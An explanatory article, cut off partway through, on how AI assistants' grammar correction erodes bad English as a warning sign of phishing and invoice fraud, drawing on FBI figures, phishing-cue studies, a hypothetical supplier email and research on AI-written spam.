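# AI writing help and the loss of bad grammar as a fraud warning sign

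## The editing request and the two people who might send it

Polishing means correcting or smoothing a text's spelling, grammar, idiom or tone without changing what it says. AI assistants such as ChatGPT do this for anyone who asks, within seconds. Many of the people who ask are non-native writers. Most of them want help with letters, essays and invoices, but some want help with scams. For years universities, software companies and the press taught the public to treat clumsy English as a sign of possible fraud, and polishing removes that sign. Gowdridge, the University of Leicester's chief financial officer, wrote in the column *Fraud and AI* (2026) that poor spelling used to make fraudulent email easier to spot and that AI is changing that.

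### What an assistant does with a draft

The user pastes in a text and adds an instruction, which may be as short as "fix my English". The assistant's language model then writes a new version of the whole text, whereas an old-fashioned spellchecker only marks particular words.

Requests like this are among the most common that AI assistants receive. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that writing was the most common work-related use. About two-thirds of the writing tasks involve changing text the user supplies, according to the United Nations University's summary of the research, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. David Deming, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most "writing" use involves tasks like summarizing, critiquing, translating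 or cutting a text to length.

"Changing a text" can mean at least four different jobs. A business letter might, for example, contain the sentence "Please to send the next payment on the new account."

- Correcting errors gives "Please send the next payment to the new account." The writer's request and almost all of the writer's words survive.
- Translating starts from another place. The writer puts the sentence in Portuguese, say, and the assistant produces the English, so a faulty English version never exists.
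- Changing tone keeps the request and alters how it sounds: "Kindly remit the next payment to our new account", or "Could you send the next one to our new account? Thanks!"
- Rewriting to persuade gives the reader reasons to comply that the draft did not contain: "To avoid any delay to your order, please send the next payment to our new account by Friday." The delay and the Friday deadline are new claims.

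Polishing, as defined above, includes correcting a message and changing its tone. Translation also keeps the content and raises most of the same problems. Persuasive rewriting is not polishing, because it adds content the writer did not supply.

Researchers who study AI's effect on prose make similar distinctions. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) uses four separate prompts, which ask for the best grammar, polish without a change of meaning, formality without added or removed content, and more natural English. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT messages, has a separate category for requests to reword, polish or translate text the student supplies, without adding new content.

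A model that rewrites a whole text can change more than the user asked. *Quantifying the Risks of Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity* (2024) found that language models altered meaning and vocabulary significantly more than ordinary writing tools did. Those models are old now, and the prompts asked for rephrasing, which invites more change than a request for correction. But *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, reports that models pushed the writer's style in the same direction whether the prompt said "improve" or only "rewrite". So a model asked only to fix the grammar may also change the tone. This matters more in a letter about money than in an essay, because changing "please send" to "please send promptly" adds a little pressure.

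### The frauds that depend on text

Four kinds of fraud rely heavily on written messages. In phishing, a scammer sends an unsolicited message that appears to come from a legitimate company and asks for passwords, card numbers or other personal details. In business email compromise, the scammer poses as an executive or a supplier to redirect a payment. A romance scammer builds what the victim believes is a relationship and then asks for money. In a recruitment scam, the victim believes a real employer has hired them, and loses money or unknowingly launders it.

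The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the number of complaints and the losses that victims reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The last column gives the average reported loss per complaint.

| Fraud | Complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | about $1,100 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |
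| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | about $40,000 |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | $363 million | about $14,700 |

These categories cover more than written messages, since the FBI counts phone calls under phishing and fake video meetings under business email compromise. The phishing losses probably also understate the harm phishing causes, because a phishing email is often the first step of another fraud and each complaint goes under a single category. Still, the difference in the last column is large. A business that falls for one false payment request can lose more money than a hundred victims of ordinary phishing combined.

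*Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails to Microsoft users, which Microsoft's researchers found in August 2026. The attackers posed as company executives and told accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. They backed this up with an invented email thread and invoices from a real software supplier. Microsoft saw signs of AI assistance in the campaign.

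The trend in losses is less uniform than such stories suggest. American losses to business email compromise rose by about 10% in 2025. In Britain, losses to invoice and mandate scams, where a customer means to pay a real supplier but pays a criminal instead, fell to £41.3 million. There were 2,305 cases, down from 4,721 in 2020. The British figures come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, as reported by the legal trade publication Today's Conveyancer. UK Finance, which represents the banks, credits their investment in prevention and the education of customers. Whatever the cause, this kind of fraud shrank in Britain even though anyone could get fluent English for free that year.

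### Why bad grammar became a warning sign

Bad grammar is a warning sign of fraud only if it is more common in fraudulent messages than in honest ones. The usual explanation for this difference has two parts, one about fraudulent messages and one about honest ones.

Honest senders include large organisations that pay people to write. Microsoft's *Protect yourself from phishing* tells users that professional companies usually have editorial staff, so an obvious mistake in an email might mean a scam. The University of St Andrews' *The clever reason scammers can’t spell* (2019) adds that computers generate much legitimate mail from templates that somebody has already checked.

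Scammers often write in a second language, according to ITPro's *Five giveaways that show an email is a phishing attack*. Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* reports that before chatbots, those who didn't know English relied on machine translation, which was often too literal and missed grammar and tone. Microsoft notes that scammers also sometimes misspell words on purpose to get past filters.

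The second half of the explanation is harder to verify than the first, because anyone can check that a bank employs writers, but there is no register of where scammers live or what they speak at home. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) relied on a survey of experts because offenders hide their locations too well for technical data to place them. Not every scammer wrote badly, even when translation was poor. The FBI's 2016 public notice *Business E-mail Compromise* described fraudulent payment requests as "well-worded", but it also asked victims to report any poorly worded or ungrammatical emails.

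The strength of the warning sign also depends on who the sender claims to be. VOA Learning English, which teaches English to foreigners, analyzed a fake Netflix email that invited the reader to visit the "Help Centre". That is the correct British spelling, but it was suspicious because Netflix is an American company. By the same reasoning, a broken sentence is a strong warning sign in a message supposedly from a bank and a much weaker one in a message supposedly from someone the reader knows speaks little English.

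### One message, two senders

Suppose that a furniture maker in England buys hinges from a six-person workshop in Portugal. Mr Harris, who pays the furniture maker's bills, is the recipient: he will read the message, and he takes no part in the conversation with the assistant. The draft reads:

> Dear Mr Harris, I inform you that our bank account is changed since this month. Please to send the next payment on the new account. The details is in the attached paper. The old account we do not use more. Thank you for work with us so many years.

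The user pastes this in and asks for correct English. The assistant returns:

> Dear Mr Harris, Our bank account changed this month. Please send the next payment to the new account. The details are in the attached document. We no longer use the old account. Thank you for working with us for so many years.

Both versions have five sentences, with the same facts and the same request. The assistant added no deadline, excuse or reassurance, so it only polished the text.

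One possible sender is the workshop's owner, who has moved to another bank and wants her customer to pay her. She has good reason to worry about her English, because advice about scams has reached honest senders as well as recipients. Falcon (2019), in *Don't Be Mistaken for a Phish*, told people at Brown University to check their own spelling and punctuation, since a reader who sees tell-tale signs of phishing may ignore, delete or report the email. The University at Buffalo's *Tips for writing emails that don’t look like phishing messages* (2019) gave much the same advice. The owner is following these recommendations when she asks for the edit.

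The other possible sender is a fraudster who has broken into the workshop's mailbox, or set up an address that looks like the workshop's, and the new account is his. The FBI's 2016 notice listed this scheme first among its older scenarios. It described the target as a business with a foreign supplier and gave "The Supplier Swindle" as one of the scheme's names. The victim often has a long-standing relationship with the real supplier, and the false request looks so much like a real one that only very close scrutiny would expose it.

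In this hypothetical, the impostor's draft is word for word the same as the owner's. This is plausible because the message is short and says only what such messages always say, and an impostor who has read the workshop's old emails can copy their English, mistakes included.

### How much a warning sign tells the reader

How Mr Harris should interpret faulty English depends on two numbers. The base rate is the share of all messages that are fraudulent, before he considers any of their features. The likelihood ratio is how often a feature appears in fraudulent messages divided by how often it appears in honest ones. It measures the feature's diagnostic value, which is how well it separates the two groups. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups and has no diagnostic value.

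Here is a sum with invented figures. (The FBI's statistics cannot supply real ones, since they count complaints and not messages.) Out of 1,000 emails announcing a new bank account, let 10 be fraudulent, a base rate of 1%. Let obvious grammatical mistakes appear in 40% of the fraudulent emails and 10% of the honest ones:

likelihood ratio = 40% ÷ 10% = 4

Of the 10 fraudulent emails, 4 contain mistakes, as do 99 of the 990 honest ones. Mr Harris therefore receives 103 emails with mistakes, of which 4, or just under 4%, are fraudulent. Mistakes raise the odds of fraud fourfold, from 1:99 to 4:99, but the great majority of emails with mistakes still come from honest people.

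Both inputs can vary. If the emails claim to come from banks, and only 1% of real bank emails contain mistakes, the ratio is 40 and nearly three in ten of those with mistakes are fraudulent. If they claim to come from small foreign workshops whose real emails contain mistakes 40% of the time, the ratio is 1 and mistakes don't help Mr Harris identify fraud.

For the assistant, the base rate is the share of editing requests that come from scammers. This can differ a lot from the share of fraudulent messages in Mr Harris's inbox, because an honest owner and an impostor may not be equally likely to ask for help, and because a scammer can send one corrected template to thousands of people.

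### Why the case is hard

Mr Harris, the person at risk, is not in the conversation and does not know it took place. If the owner of the workshop asked whether a message she had received was a scam, the assistant could question and warn her, and she could decide for herself. It cannot do this for Mr Harris, and it will never learn whether he paid or whom. He does have a better defence than looking for bad grammar. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) advises businesses to verify any change of account details through a second channel, and a phone call to a number already on file would show whether the change was genuine. But the errors in the draft matter most if he would not otherwise have thought to call.

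Editing the message is ordinary help that a bilingual colleague would give without a thought. The assistant adds no false statement. If the message contains a lie, it is about who owns the account, and it was there before the edit. The subject of the message does deserve attention, because the FBI tells businesses to check changes of bank account. But real suppliers also change banks and have to tell their customers.

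Nobody designed the protection that the edit takes away. The errors warned Mr Harris only because the impostor could not write better English, and the impostor would gladly have removed them himself. The same errors work against the owner, whose honest message may end up in the spam folder because of a few incorrect verbs, so the edit helps both her and the impostor avoid suspicion.

The assistant has only the draft and the instruction, and it can't see who sent them. Should it correct the English, decline, or do something in between? How much would its choice affect what happens to Mr Harris's next payment?

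## How well bad grammar separates fraud from honest mail

How much the edit exposes Mr Harris depends on how much the mistakes were protecting him. They protect him only if they are common in fraudulent emails and much rarer in honest ones, and if he notices them and acts on them. Researchers have studied each of these conditions, but most counts of mistakes cover only fraudulent email.

### Mistakes in fraudulent mail

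*F for Fake* (Blythe, Petrie and Clark, 2011) analysed 100 scam emails that the anti-phishing website MillerSmiles had archived over a few days in October 2009. Of these, 82 claimed to come from banks or building societies. Half contained one or two obvious mistakes, and 11 contained three or more. The usual mistakes were a missing "the", a wrong tense, or a wrong form of a word, as in "we advice you". The other 38 emails contained no obvious mistakes, even though ChatGPT was not released until thirteen years later. Many of the correctly spelled emails used text from real advertisements for banking or security services, so the scammers did not have to write all of the English themselves.

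*Peering into the Phish Bowl* (Neil, Dawkins and colleagues, 2023), a study done with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found a much higher rate than the earlier count did. Of the 59 phishing emails it examined, 50 (85%) had spelling or grammar irregularities. The emails came from "phish bowls", public galleries where colleges post phishing emails that their staff and students have reported. Three researchers independently scored the emails against the NIST Phish Scale, a checklist of 23 cues for judging how hard a phishing email is to spot. For each email, two of the three then compared their scores and agreed on a final one. Irregularities made up 204 of the 754 cue instances they counted, far more than any other cue, and averaged about four in each email that had any.

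Phishing is unlikely to have become worse written between 2009 and 2023, and the two figures don't show that it did. Blythe and colleagues counted obvious mistakes. Neil and colleagues checked each email against a list that included irregularities, so they probably recorded small slips that a quicker reading would miss. The emails also differed. A scammer imitating a bank can copy plenty of professional text, but the phish bowls included fake job announcements and notices about college accounts, which a scammer may have to write himself.

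The bigger problem is how an email gets into a phish bowl. Somebody has to recognise it as suspicious and report it. If mistakes help people to recognise phishing, emails with mistakes will be over-represented in the collection. Suppose that 1,000 phishing emails reach a college and exactly half contain mistakes. Recipients report 10% of the emails with mistakes but only 2% of the clean ones:

- with mistakes: 500 × 10% = 50 reported
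- without mistakes: 500 × 2% = 10 reported

The gallery now holds 60 emails, and 83% of them contain mistakes, although the true share is 50%. These reporting rates are invented, but they show that a modest difference in reporting could produce a figure like 85% by itself. Neil and colleagues acknowledge that their sample includes only emails somebody detected. MillerSmiles also collects reported scams, so the 2009 sample probably overrepresents emails with mistakes too, and the true share of clean phishing emails that year may have been higher than 38%.

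Neither study examined honest mail, so even a perfect count of irregularities in fraudulent emails would supply only one of the two rates needed for the likelihood ratio. If 85% of fraudulent emails and 10% of honest ones contain irregularities, the ratio is 8.5. If a strict checklist also finds irregularities in 40% of honest emails, the ratio is about 2.

### The comparison with honest mail

Parsons, Butavicius and colleagues (2015), in *Do Users Focus on the Correct Cues*, examined 25 phishing emails and 25 genuine ones on subjects such as banking, shopping and social networking. Five experts, four psychologists and one person with a doctorate in information security, rated every email on 13 cues that earlier research had suggested. For most cues, they rated their agreement with a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

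The experts rated how much they agreed that each email had spelling or grammatical irregularities. Phishing emails averaged 2.35 and genuine emails 1.62. Both averages fall on the "disagree" side of the scale, so the experts did not find the typical phishing email badly written, though they were less sure it was well written than they were for genuine emails. The gap was wider when they rated whether the links in the email were legitimate, with phishing emails averaging 2.01 and genuine emails 4.16.

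The gaps are 0.73 points for mistakes and 2.15 points for links, but a gap of a given size means more when the ratings within each group lie close together. A standardised difference takes account of this by dividing the gap by the typical spread within the groups (the pooled standard deviation):

mistakes: (2.35 − 1.62) ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.9

links: (4.16 − 2.01) ÷ 0.56 ≈ 3.9

Suppose someone draws one phishing email and one genuine email at random and guesses that the one with the higher rating for mistakes is the phishing email. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.9 makes that guess right about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With a difference of 3.9, a guess based on the links would be right more than 99% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to seven of the cues. The averages come from Parsons and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated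 from their averages and standard deviations.

| Cue (what the experts rated) | Phishing average | Genuine average | Standardised difference | Correct guesses between two emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links look legitimate | 2.01 | 4.16 | 3.9 | over 99% |
| Sender looks legitimate | 3.07 | 4.40 | 1.7 | 89% |
| Personalised to the recipient | 1.47 | 3.18 | 1.6 | 87% |
| Message is consistent | 4.08 | 4.54 | 1.0 | 75% |
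| Spelling or grammar irregularities | 2.35 | 1.62 | 0.9 | 73% |
| Urgent | 2.98 | 2.44 | 0.7 | 70% |
| Visual presentation looks legitimate | 3.49 | 3.90 | 0.4 | 62% |

Bad grammar was a real warning sign, but the weakest of the five that passed the study's test of statistical significance, and it only just passed. The estimate is also rough, because with 25 emails in each group the true standardised difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4.

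The figure for links needs a different caution, because an expert who decides that a link is illegitimate has nearly decided that the email is phishing. Somebody who doesn't know how to read a web address would learn much less from the links than the experts did. Mistakes are weaker evidence, but people can spot them without technical knowledge, which helps explain why looking for them became such popular advice.

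The averages also hide differences in severity. Ratings for mistakes varied more among the phishing emails (standard deviation 1.03) than among the genuine ones (0.60), which suggests that both groups had slight irregularities but the badly garbled emails were mostly phishing. A garbled email may therefore deserve much more suspicion than the 0.9 difference in averages implies. But few of the phishing emails can have been that garbled, since their average rating was 2.35.

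The genuine emails in this comparison came from the kind of organisation that pays people to write, so the difference would be smaller, and might disappear, for mail from a small foreign workshop. The emails are also old, because Parsons and colleagues reused them from an experiment published in 2013, when scammers had to find a more skilled writer to improve their English.

### What readers do with the sign

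In the second half of the same study, Parsons and colleagues examined which cues people use. In the 2013 experiment, 59 students had sorted the 50 emails without being told that it concerned phishing. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the student kept a genuine email or deleted a phishing one. The students got barely half the emails right, scoring 55% on emails without mistakes and 43% on emails with them.

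This looks backwards, because a warning sign should make phishing easier to spot. It may have happened because the students kept too much of their mail. A student who kept every email without reading it would be right about all the genuine emails and wrong about all the phishing emails, so he would do badly on any group that was mostly phishing, whatever its members had in common. The paper gives the numbers to check this for one cue, personalisation. Of the 17 personalised emails, 2 were phishing, and of the 33 others, 23 were. This student would score 88% on the personalised emails and 30% on the rest, and so would seem to be using personalisation expertly.

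Parsons and colleagues accept that their results can't isolate the effect of any single cue, because each email contained several. For the same reason, their scores can't establish their better-known conclusion that people rely on poor cues, such as professional design and legal disclaimers, though it may be true. To isolate the effect of writing mistakes, an experiment would have to change only the mistakes and keep the rest of the email the same.

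When asked, many people say they look for bad grammar. Ramsey reported in *Are AI chatbots risking a new wave of convincing scams?* (2023) that 54% of 1,235 members of Which?, the British consumer organisation, used poor spelling and grammar to help them identify scam messages. The survey took place in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, so it probably reflects habits formed earlier. The habit did not vanish at once. In _Oh, sh*t! I actually opened the document!_ (2024), a study of people reading email in virtual reality headsets, participants found grammatical cues as helpful as logical ones, such as an improbable request. One explained, "don't think the hackers have good grammar".

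In *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021) asked 297 Americans without technical training to recall one suspicious email. When asked what had stood out, 76% chose the action the email requested, 52% its subject matter, 44% its links and 41% its mistakes or poor quality. Almost all of the emails (95%) had arrived unexpectedly. These results come closer than a survey of habits to showing how much grammar matters compared with everything else in an email. However, people had already found these emails suspicious, and the list might be different for emails they believed.

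The stories Wash and colleagues collected are more useful than the percentages because they show what readers do when they notice a mistake. One person received a message that appeared to come from Amazon and said they owed money. It contained misspellings and an odd-looking link, so the person opened the real Amazon website, checked their account and found no such order. The misspellings did not prove fraud, but they contributed to the suspicion that prompted the check. In the study, 73% of respondents took at least one extra step of this kind. Even a fairly weak sign can be useful if it only prompts a quick check.

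The check matters because poorly written mail can also be honest, and a reader who simply deletes it can miss a real alert. Another respondent received an emailed fraud alert and called the unfamiliar telephone number it gave, but became suspicious of the questions and ended the call. The respondent then called the company on a known number and learned that the alert was real, and merely "poorly constructed".

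There is little evidence that people who worry about grammar are better at catching phishing. Blythe and colleagues ran an online test in which 224 people tried to tell phishing emails from genuine advertisements and charity appeals. Participants also said whether spelling and grammatical mistakes in an official email would make them suspicious, and their answers did not predict how accurately they sorted the emails. They caught most of the phishing but failed to recognise more than half of the genuine emails. In *Errors, Irregularities, and Misdirection*, Ackerley, Morrison and colleagues (2022) asked 145 people to describe the cues they used, and found no significant relationship between the types of cue people named and a separate measure of their skill with phishing cues.

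The parts of an email people look at may matter more than the warning signs they say they check for. In the eye-tracking study *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), 64% of participants who did not fall for the phishing emails paid attention to the sender's address, compared with 36% of those who fell for them. This fits the findings of Parsons and colleagues, whose experts rated the sender well above grammar. The difference doesn't prove that looking at the address protected anyone, since careful people may look at everything. Some participants noticed something suspicious but still trusted the email.

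Blythe and colleagues interviewed eight blind people who use software that reads email aloud. A misspelled word that a sighted person might skim over sounds garbled in a synthetic voice. "I've never thought of my screen reader as a security device before," one interviewee said. None of the sample scams fooled the eight, but they were also very experienced computer users. In the larger online test, blind and partially sighted participants did no better than sighted ones.

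Mistakes are better evidence of fraud than their absence is of safety, though many readers rely on both. In the invented figures used earlier, 10 of 1,000 emails are fraudulent, and mistakes appear in 40% of the fraudulent emails and 10% of the honest ones. That leaves 6 fraudulent emails and 891 honest ones without mistakes. The chance that an email without mistakes is fraudulent is therefore 6 in 897, or about 0.7%, compared with 1% for all the emails, so correct English should hardly reassure Mr Harris.

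Good English does seem to reassure people. All the participants in *Falling for Phishing* (2021) looked for a professional appearance, including correct spelling, and this sometimes outweighed doubts they already had. One noticed that a supposed Amazon receipt did not name the product, but would still have clicked the link because the email looked professional. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), where the AI-written phishing was personalised as well as fluent, participants rated it less suspicious (2.75 out of 5) than honest office email (3.11). If readers treat good English as evidence of honesty, polishing a fraudulent message gives them a reason to trust it, in addition to removing a warning sign.

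### Recipients who read in a second language

Readers have to know a language fairly well to notice when something is wrong with it. *Why They Ignore English Emails* (Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 862 Germans, South Koreans and Japanese, none of whom spoke English as a first language. Their concerns included difficulty identifying errors and unnatural language, according to the journal version, *Experiences, Behavioral Tendencies, and Concerns of Non-Native English Speakers* (2022). Clumsy and fluent sentences may look much the same to these readers, so they may lose little warning when an AI assistant corrects a fraudulent email.

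In a role-playing task, participants were more likely to ignore an English email without careful inspection than one in their own language, especially if they lacked confidence in English. Ignoring email protects people from phishing, so reading in a second language does not automatically make them easier to defraud, though they also miss honest mail. In their own languages, the German and South Korean participants generally followed an email's instructions without close inspection. A scammer might therefore gain more by having a message translated into German than by having his English corrected.

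The reader's fluency in English seems to matter a good deal. *Linguistic Protection from Phishing* (2025) tested 400 people living in the United States, 100 native speakers each of Mandarin, Korean, Spanish and English. All were fluent in English, and those who had learned it as a second language were at lower risk from phishing than the native English speakers. *Linguistic Hooks* (2026) found a different result for people with limited English. It sent test phishing emails to 19 African refugees in the United States, and to larger groups of African immigrant and American-born students. The recently resettled refugees often ignored phishing emails or failed to recognise them as phishing. Their group was small, and the researchers attributed the refugees' difficulties to low digital literacy as well as to language.

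Together, these studies suggest that how useful bad grammar is as a warning depends about as much on the reader as on the writer. An English bookkeeper such as Mr Harris can tell that "The details is in the attached paper" is wrong, but a Polish bookkeeper who learned English at school might not notice the mistake.

### Whether scammers make mistakes on purpose

All of this assumes that scammers would write better if they could. According to a popular theory, they don't want to, because a bad email puts off sceptical people and leaves the gullible ones. The theory goes back to *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012), an economic theory paper from Microsoft Research.

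Herley was interested in the advance-fee scam, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks the victim to pay some expenses first. Sending the first email costs almost nothing. The expense begins when people reply, because the scammer then has to correspond with each of them, sometimes for a long time, and most will become suspicious and drop out before they pay. Call the share of repliers who would eventually pay *d*, the gain from each of them *G*, and the cost of a conversation that leads nowhere *C*. Answering everybody who replies makes a profit only if

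*d* × *G* > (1 − *d*) × *C*

If 1% of the people who reply would pay, the gain from each victim has to be more than 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation for the scammer to profit.

An absurd email could earn a scammer more than a believable one, as an example with invented figures shows. Each victim pays $2,000, and each wasted conversation costs the scammer $20. A believable email attracts 1,000 replies, of which 5 lead to payment. The scammer takes in $10,000 but spends $19,900 on the other 995 people, for a loss of $9,900. An absurd email attracts only 100 replies, of which 3 lead to payment. The scammer takes in $6,000 and spends $1,940 on the other 97, for a profit of $4,060. The absurd email loses two victims but avoids 898 wasted conversations.

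Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. A scammer who can invent stolen millions, corrupt officials and wicked in-laws could easily name a different country. Herley's explanation is that naming the country everybody associates with the scam makes sense if the purpose is to drive away everybody who has heard of it.

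Herley's explanation concerns the far-fetched story and the name of the country, not spelling or grammar. He says that the scam requires "mastery of a language that is non-native for a majority of Nigerians", which doesn't fit the idea that the bad English is deliberate. Others have extended his explanation to cover mistakes, as the title of the University of St Andrews' article, *The clever reason scammers can't spell*, suggests. The extension has some logic, because if half of all readers look for bad grammar, a badly written email should lose many of the readers who would have caught on later. But for the trick to be profitable, mistakes would have to discourage wary readers much more than gullible ones, and Herley offers no measurements of that.

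Even Herley's original argument has thin support. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he counted the emails scammers send and had no data on which ones succeed. Most "Nigerian" emails might come from beginners who rarely make any money. The critique also offers more ordinary explanations for the format. New scammers may copy relatives and friends who did well with it, and a scam sometimes needs local accomplices, documents or a fake minister in a government office, which are hard to arrange in a country where the scammer knows nobody. Evidence that many scammers falsely claim to be in Nigeria would favour Herley, but not decisively, since Nigeria might simply be a good setting for the story.

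Bad grammar in fraudulent mail may simply mean that the writer could not do better. Some misspellings are deliberate, but the purpose Microsoft describes is to get past spam filters, which has nothing to do with choosing gullible readers.

The theory covers only scams in which replies take a lot of work to handle. Herley treats mass spam as a case where *C* is close to zero, so the sender has no reason to discourage anybody. A phishing email that leads to a fake login page is similar, because the page collects passwords without any conversation. In invoice fraud, the impostor has chosen Mr Harris in advance and gains nothing by making him suspicious. If a chatbot can handle the correspondence in an advance-fee scam, *C* falls there too, and the scammer has less reason to filter.

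A scammer who wants mistakes in his first email will not ask an assistant to remove them. He might still ask for help with the later messages, once a victim has replied and he no longer wants to put anybody off. So even if Herley's theory is right, an assistant has little reason to think its corrections are harmless.

### What official advice tells people to look for

Advice to the public has partly moved away from grammar. Wash and colleagues listed poor grammar and spelling among the cues that the most widely shared phishing training taught in 2021. Microsoft still tells users that obvious mistakes might mean a scam, and the NIST Phish Scale has an entry for spelling and grammar mistakes. In 2015, Parsons and colleagues recommended more careful training that would explain that poor spelling is common in genuine emails and that some phishing emails contain no mistakes.

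Other lists now leave grammar out. For the Which? article, Ramsey asked banks, government agencies and other organisations that scammers often impersonate what people should watch for. The resulting list has eight points:

- whether the message addresses the reader by name and includes personal details
- whether it asks for sensitive data, such as a password
- attachments
- links
- the sender's address
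- urgency, which HMRC, the British tax authority, said its own emails about refunds do not use
- requests to move money to a "safe account", which Barclays said no genuine bank would make
- blurred or outdated logos

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) built a collection of matched phishing and legitimate workplace emails and labelled each for six cues that awareness training commonly covers. The cues are links, attachments, generic greetings, urgent language, outside senders and requests for personal information, but not bad grammar.

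The Which? list includes links, sender and personalisation, the three cues that best separated phishing from genuine mail in Parsons and colleagues' ratings. The list suits mass phishing, which has to imitate a large organisation to thousands of strangers, but it would help Mr Harris much less. The message about the new bank account greets him by name, asks for no password, sets no deadline and contains no link. It has an attachment, but so would an honest notice with new bank details. If the impostor has broken into the workshop's mailbox, even the sender's address is correct.

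The FBI's advice to confirm such a change through a second channel does not depend on how the message looks or reads. If Mr Harris calls the workshop, it makes no difference whether the email said "the details is" or "the details are".

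## What fluent prose adds to a scam

The mistakes in the message about the new bank account gave Mr Harris a modest reason to call the workshop, and correcting them removes that reason. The impostor's uplift is how much more successful he is with the assistant's help than he would have been without it. Without the assistant, he might not have sent the uncorrected draft. If it refuses and he gets the same correction from another program five minutes later, its help would have saved him only five minutes.

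### Four kinds of help

A language model can help a scammer in at least four ways:

- Fewer errors. "The details is" becomes "the details are", and the reader loses a warning sign.
- More versions. The scammer gets twenty wordings of one message and can find out which of them works best.
- New languages. A scammer who writes only Portuguese can approach bookkeepers in England, Germany or Japan.
- Personal detail. The model collects facts about each recipient and builds the message around them, so that it mentions his employer, his hobby or a conference he might attend.

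Polishing a scam message reduces its errors. It can also produce a few versions of the message, because a model rarely corrects a text in exactly the same way twice. Translation puts the message into new languages. Neither adds content, so any personal detail has to come from the scammer. Mr Harris's name and the many years of business with the workshop were already in the draft.

Correcting the errors in a scam email gains the impostor money only from recipients who would have avoided paying because of those errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 bookkeepers each receive an uncorrected message like this one. 40 of them notice the mistakes, and 20 of those 40 call the supplier to check, but 12 of the 20 call about every change of bank details, however well the email reads. The mistakes therefore protect 8 of the 100 bookkeepers, and correcting them gains the impostors at most 8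 more payments.

### AI in the emails scammers send

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much malicious email comes from language models. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda Networks to study hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

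Nobody can say for certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email, so the researchers calibrated three detectors on emails whose origin was clearer. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the share of those emails that a detector labels as AI-written is its false positive rate. The researchers also generated a varied set of AI emails to check the detectors on text that certainly came from a model.

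An example with invented figures shows how the two checks work together. A detector flags 2% of the emails from before ChatGPT and 90% of the emails known to come from a model. This month it flags 50% of all spam. The true share of AI-written spam is then

(50% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) ≈ 55%

The detector's misses outweigh its false alarms here, so the share it flags is an underestimate.

All three detectors showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, Hao and colleagues estimated that models generated at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email compromise in April 2025. The estimates cover only emails that Barracuda recognised as malicious. They are also twenty months old, so today's shares may well be higher.

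AI was much rarer in business email compromise (14%) than in spam (51%), although business email compromise causes larger losses. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes these attacks as precise and typically aimed at one senior person. A scammer who needs one good email has less use for a tool that produces thousands, and the FBI was already calling such requests "well-worded" in 2016. These emails also tend to be short, which gives detectors less text to analyze, so the 14% may be a larger underestimate than the 51%.

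A detector works on the finished text, so it may flag either an email that a model wrote from scratch or a scammer's own draft that a model rewrote. To find out what scammers wanted from AI, the researchers compared emails that seemed AI-written with those that seemed human. The AI emails were more formal and sophisticated, with fewer grammatical errors, but they were about as urgent as the others. Hao concluded that attackers mainly use AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors "rather than altering attack strategies" (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). In an interview, Hao named getting past spam filters as another main purpose (Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

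That makes polishing a likely use, but it doesn't prove that scammers asked for it, because models write formal, correct English whatever the request. A spammer who typed "write me an advertisement for cheap loans" would also end up with fewer errors than one who wrote it himself. The unchanged urgency is better evidence of polishing, because a scammer who wanted new methods of persuasion would probably have produced emails that pressed the reader differently. None of this shows whether the cleaner emails earned more, since the researchers counted emails, not victims.

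Some of the AI-written spam emails in the same data looked like rewordings of a single message, which is evidence that AI also helps by producing more versions. Barracuda compares this with A/B testing, in which marketers send out two wordings and keep the one that gets more responses.

Microsoft's account of the August 2026 invoice campaign suggests a different role for AI, in helping to build the email template. Smalley lists extensive comments in the emails' code, neatly labelled sections and very uniform templates as signs of AI, none of which concerns grammar. Microsoft said it could not establish how much of the content AI had generated. Its researchers saw the number of deceptions in a single email as new. The fake email thread, for instance, needed good English to be believable, but creating it took more than good English.

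### Click rates for human and AI authors

Some researchers have measured AI's effect on victims more directly, by sending people harmless phishing emails and counting the clicks. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, August 2026) is the most useful of these experiments for separating the effect of fluency from that of personal detail. It involved about 7,700 employees of a German university, who knew that a phishing exercise was coming but not when.

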